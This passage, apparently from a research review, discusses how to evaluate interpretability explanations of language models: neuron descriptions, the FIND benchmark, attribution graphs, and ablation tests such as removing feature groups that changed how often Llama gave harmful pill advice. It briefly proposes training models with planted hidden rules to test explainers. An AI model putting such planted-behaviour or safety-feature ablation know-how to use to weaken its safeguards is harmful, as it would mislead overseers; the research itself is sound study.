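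With a description that omits the exception, the evaluator can still predict the other eight correctly. If it guesses on the remaining two, its expected score is (8 + 2/3) / 10, or about 0.87, even though the description is wrong about an entire continent. South America has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so a test of ten randomly chosen countries has about a 53% chance of including none of them and missing the exception altogether.

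The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the models' descriptions captured overall behaviour but missed local details. GPT-4's descriptions of functions that manipulate strings of letters averaged 0.82 on the three-way test, but the code it wrote to imitate them succeeded only 23% of the time on an exact-match test. Part of that gap may reflect the difficulty of writing correct code.

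The describers in FIND date from 2023, and current models would probably miss fewer exceptions, but the three-way test would be no more sensitive to the exceptions they still missed. Schwettmann and colleagues also point out that FIND evaluates global explanations, so it doesn't directly measure how often local explanations fail.

### What each can borrow

Evaluators of neuron descriptions can borrow the practice of changing something and observing the result, as Huang and colleagues did in their intervention test. Such tests are still uncommon. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists 11 studies that correlate simulated with true activations but only three that intervene on the model.

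More recent work on feature descriptions often includes both kinds of evidence. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses all four FADE scores, one of which measures whether a feature pushes the output in the described direction. *SAEExplainer* (2026) scores a description on the texts that activate the feature, the feature's effect on the output, and whether a language model can use the description to write new texts that activate the feature.

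Shuffled controls are common in neuron evaluation. When Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with random neurons, the average F1 score fell from 0.56 to zero, so the real descriptions contained information about their own neurons. Evaluators of local explanations can use this control if the replacement explanation supports the same answer to the same input. Both kinds of evaluation also need a baseline with no explanation.

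The missing and extra labels tests could be useful for local explanations too. An evaluator could start with a planted cause, such as an instruction to reject casually worded applications, and write three explanations: a correct one, one that is too narrow because it blames only the phrase "pretty good", and one that is too broad because it blames any mention of the applicant's personality. A sound test should give the correct explanation the highest score. If it didn't, the evaluator would need to add counterfactuals that distinguish the three.

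Planted exceptions like those in FIND would provide a harder test. Researchers could train a model to follow one rule for most applicants and another for a small group, then ask it to explain a decision about someone in that group. An explanation that gave the general rule would sound right and predict most other decisions, but it would be false for that one. The results might not apply to behaviour that wasn't planted. Karvonen and colleagues note that findings about planted habits can vary significantly with how researchers trained the model.

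*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) applies a neuron-style score to more local material. It uses a simulator to score descriptions of features, whole activations, and the difference between two activations from a pair of inputs. If the inputs differ in only one detail, a description of the activation difference concerns what that detail changed inside the model, but it does not establish that the internal change affected the answer.

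### From neuron descriptions to an explanation of one output

Accurate descriptions of features do not necessarily explain a particular answer. A feature described as "Texas" may be active when a model answers "Austin" to the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Many other features are active at the same time, so this alone does not show that the model used Texas to reach its answer. In CHIVE, lists of feature descriptions did not help simulators predict behaviour.

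The missing information is which features mattered for a given output and how they worked together. Researchers estimate both with circuit tracing, which produces an "attribution graph" of the neurons or features that contributed to the output and the connections between them. People then have to interpret the graph, which can take one to two hours. In late 2025, Feldhus and Kopf called fully automatic descriptions of arbitrary circuits an open challenge. Two systems from 2026 attempt part of this task.

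Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, estimate a neuron's contribution to an output by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the output changes with it:

$$\text{attribution} = a \times \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation and $y$ is the sum of the model's scores for its five most likely next tokens. If a neuron's activation is 2 and $y$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, its attribution is 1. This only estimates the effect of removing the neuron, because the rate may change as the activation falls.

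ADAG then groups neurons that respond to similar parts of the input and have similar effects on the output. A language model describes each group, and a simulator uses the description to predict which input words drive the group and which next tokens it promotes. On eight groups assembled by hand for the Dallas question, the language models' descriptions averaged correlations of 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for a human expert's descriptions. This comparison gives the language models an advantage, because their scores come from the best of 20 attempts.

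These scores test whether a description matches the estimated contributions. To find out whether a group affects the answer, Arora and colleagues set its activations to zero. Llama 3.1 8B normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, as expected if the group helped to identify the state. Removing most other groups had little effect.

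In another experiment, the labels sometimes conflicted with the effects of removing the labelled groups. On one prompt, the same model gave harmful advice about pills in 28% of its responses. Removing a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, which fits the label. But removing "medication safety deflection" lowered it to zero, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%, both the opposite of what the labels suggest.

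The labels may still describe what the groups respond to. Removing a group can also disrupt more than the function in its label. Arora and colleagues suspect that another group, whose removal also stopped the harmful advice, supports instruction-following in general. An accurate description of what a group responds to is therefore not enough to predict the effect of removing it.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method. They give GPT-5 mini the descriptions of the features in a graph and ask it to sort related ones into groups. It found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. It missed the features for that step in two of the other three graphs, and the third contained none.

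GPT-5 mini also received the question and the target model's three most likely next words. It could have inferred that Texas was the intermediate step without the feature descriptions, although it still had to find features that fit. A useful baseline would give it only the question and answer and ask for the likely steps. If it named Texas nearly every time, we could learn little from the 97 successes about how much the descriptions contributed.

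Patel and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a separate intervention. Suppressing the intermediate group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying the group raised it. The researchers acknowledge that their grouping method ignores where features occur in the model and how they influence one another. On arithmetic problems, the method's labels were too coarse to show the known steps of the computation.

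An explanation assembled from neuron descriptions thus makes several claims beyond the descriptions themselves, and each needs its own test:

- **The description holds for this text.** The evaluator can check whether the described concept is what activated the neuron here. If an explanation cites ten neurons, each with a description that is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten are right only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time.
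- **The feature mattered for this output.** The evaluator can remove it and run the model again on the same input. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the result with a run in which the sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activation without any edit. Otherwise, errors in the rebuilding could look like an effect of the feature.
- **The features combined as described.** The evaluator can remove them separately and together. Suppose removing either of two features lowers the probability of "Austin" from 96% to 95%, but removing both lowers it to 30%. Each can replace the other, and separate tests would wrongly suggest that neither matters.
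- **The explanation leaves out nothing important.** The evaluator can keep only the features it mentions, set the rest to their average activations and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

Attribution graphs need such tests because, as *DifFRACT* (2026) points out, an internally consistent graph may still mispredict the original model's behaviour. *DifFRACT*, which traces circuits in an image generator, removes up to 30 influential features one at a time and compares the effects with the graph's predictions.

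A circuit that explains a model's general ability may also differ from the one the model uses for a particular question. *Query Circuits* (2025) traces circuits for individual questions and measures how much they overlap with a circuit for the whole task. It calls circuits and sparse autoencoders incomplete explanations because they do not cover all the features the model creates and uses.
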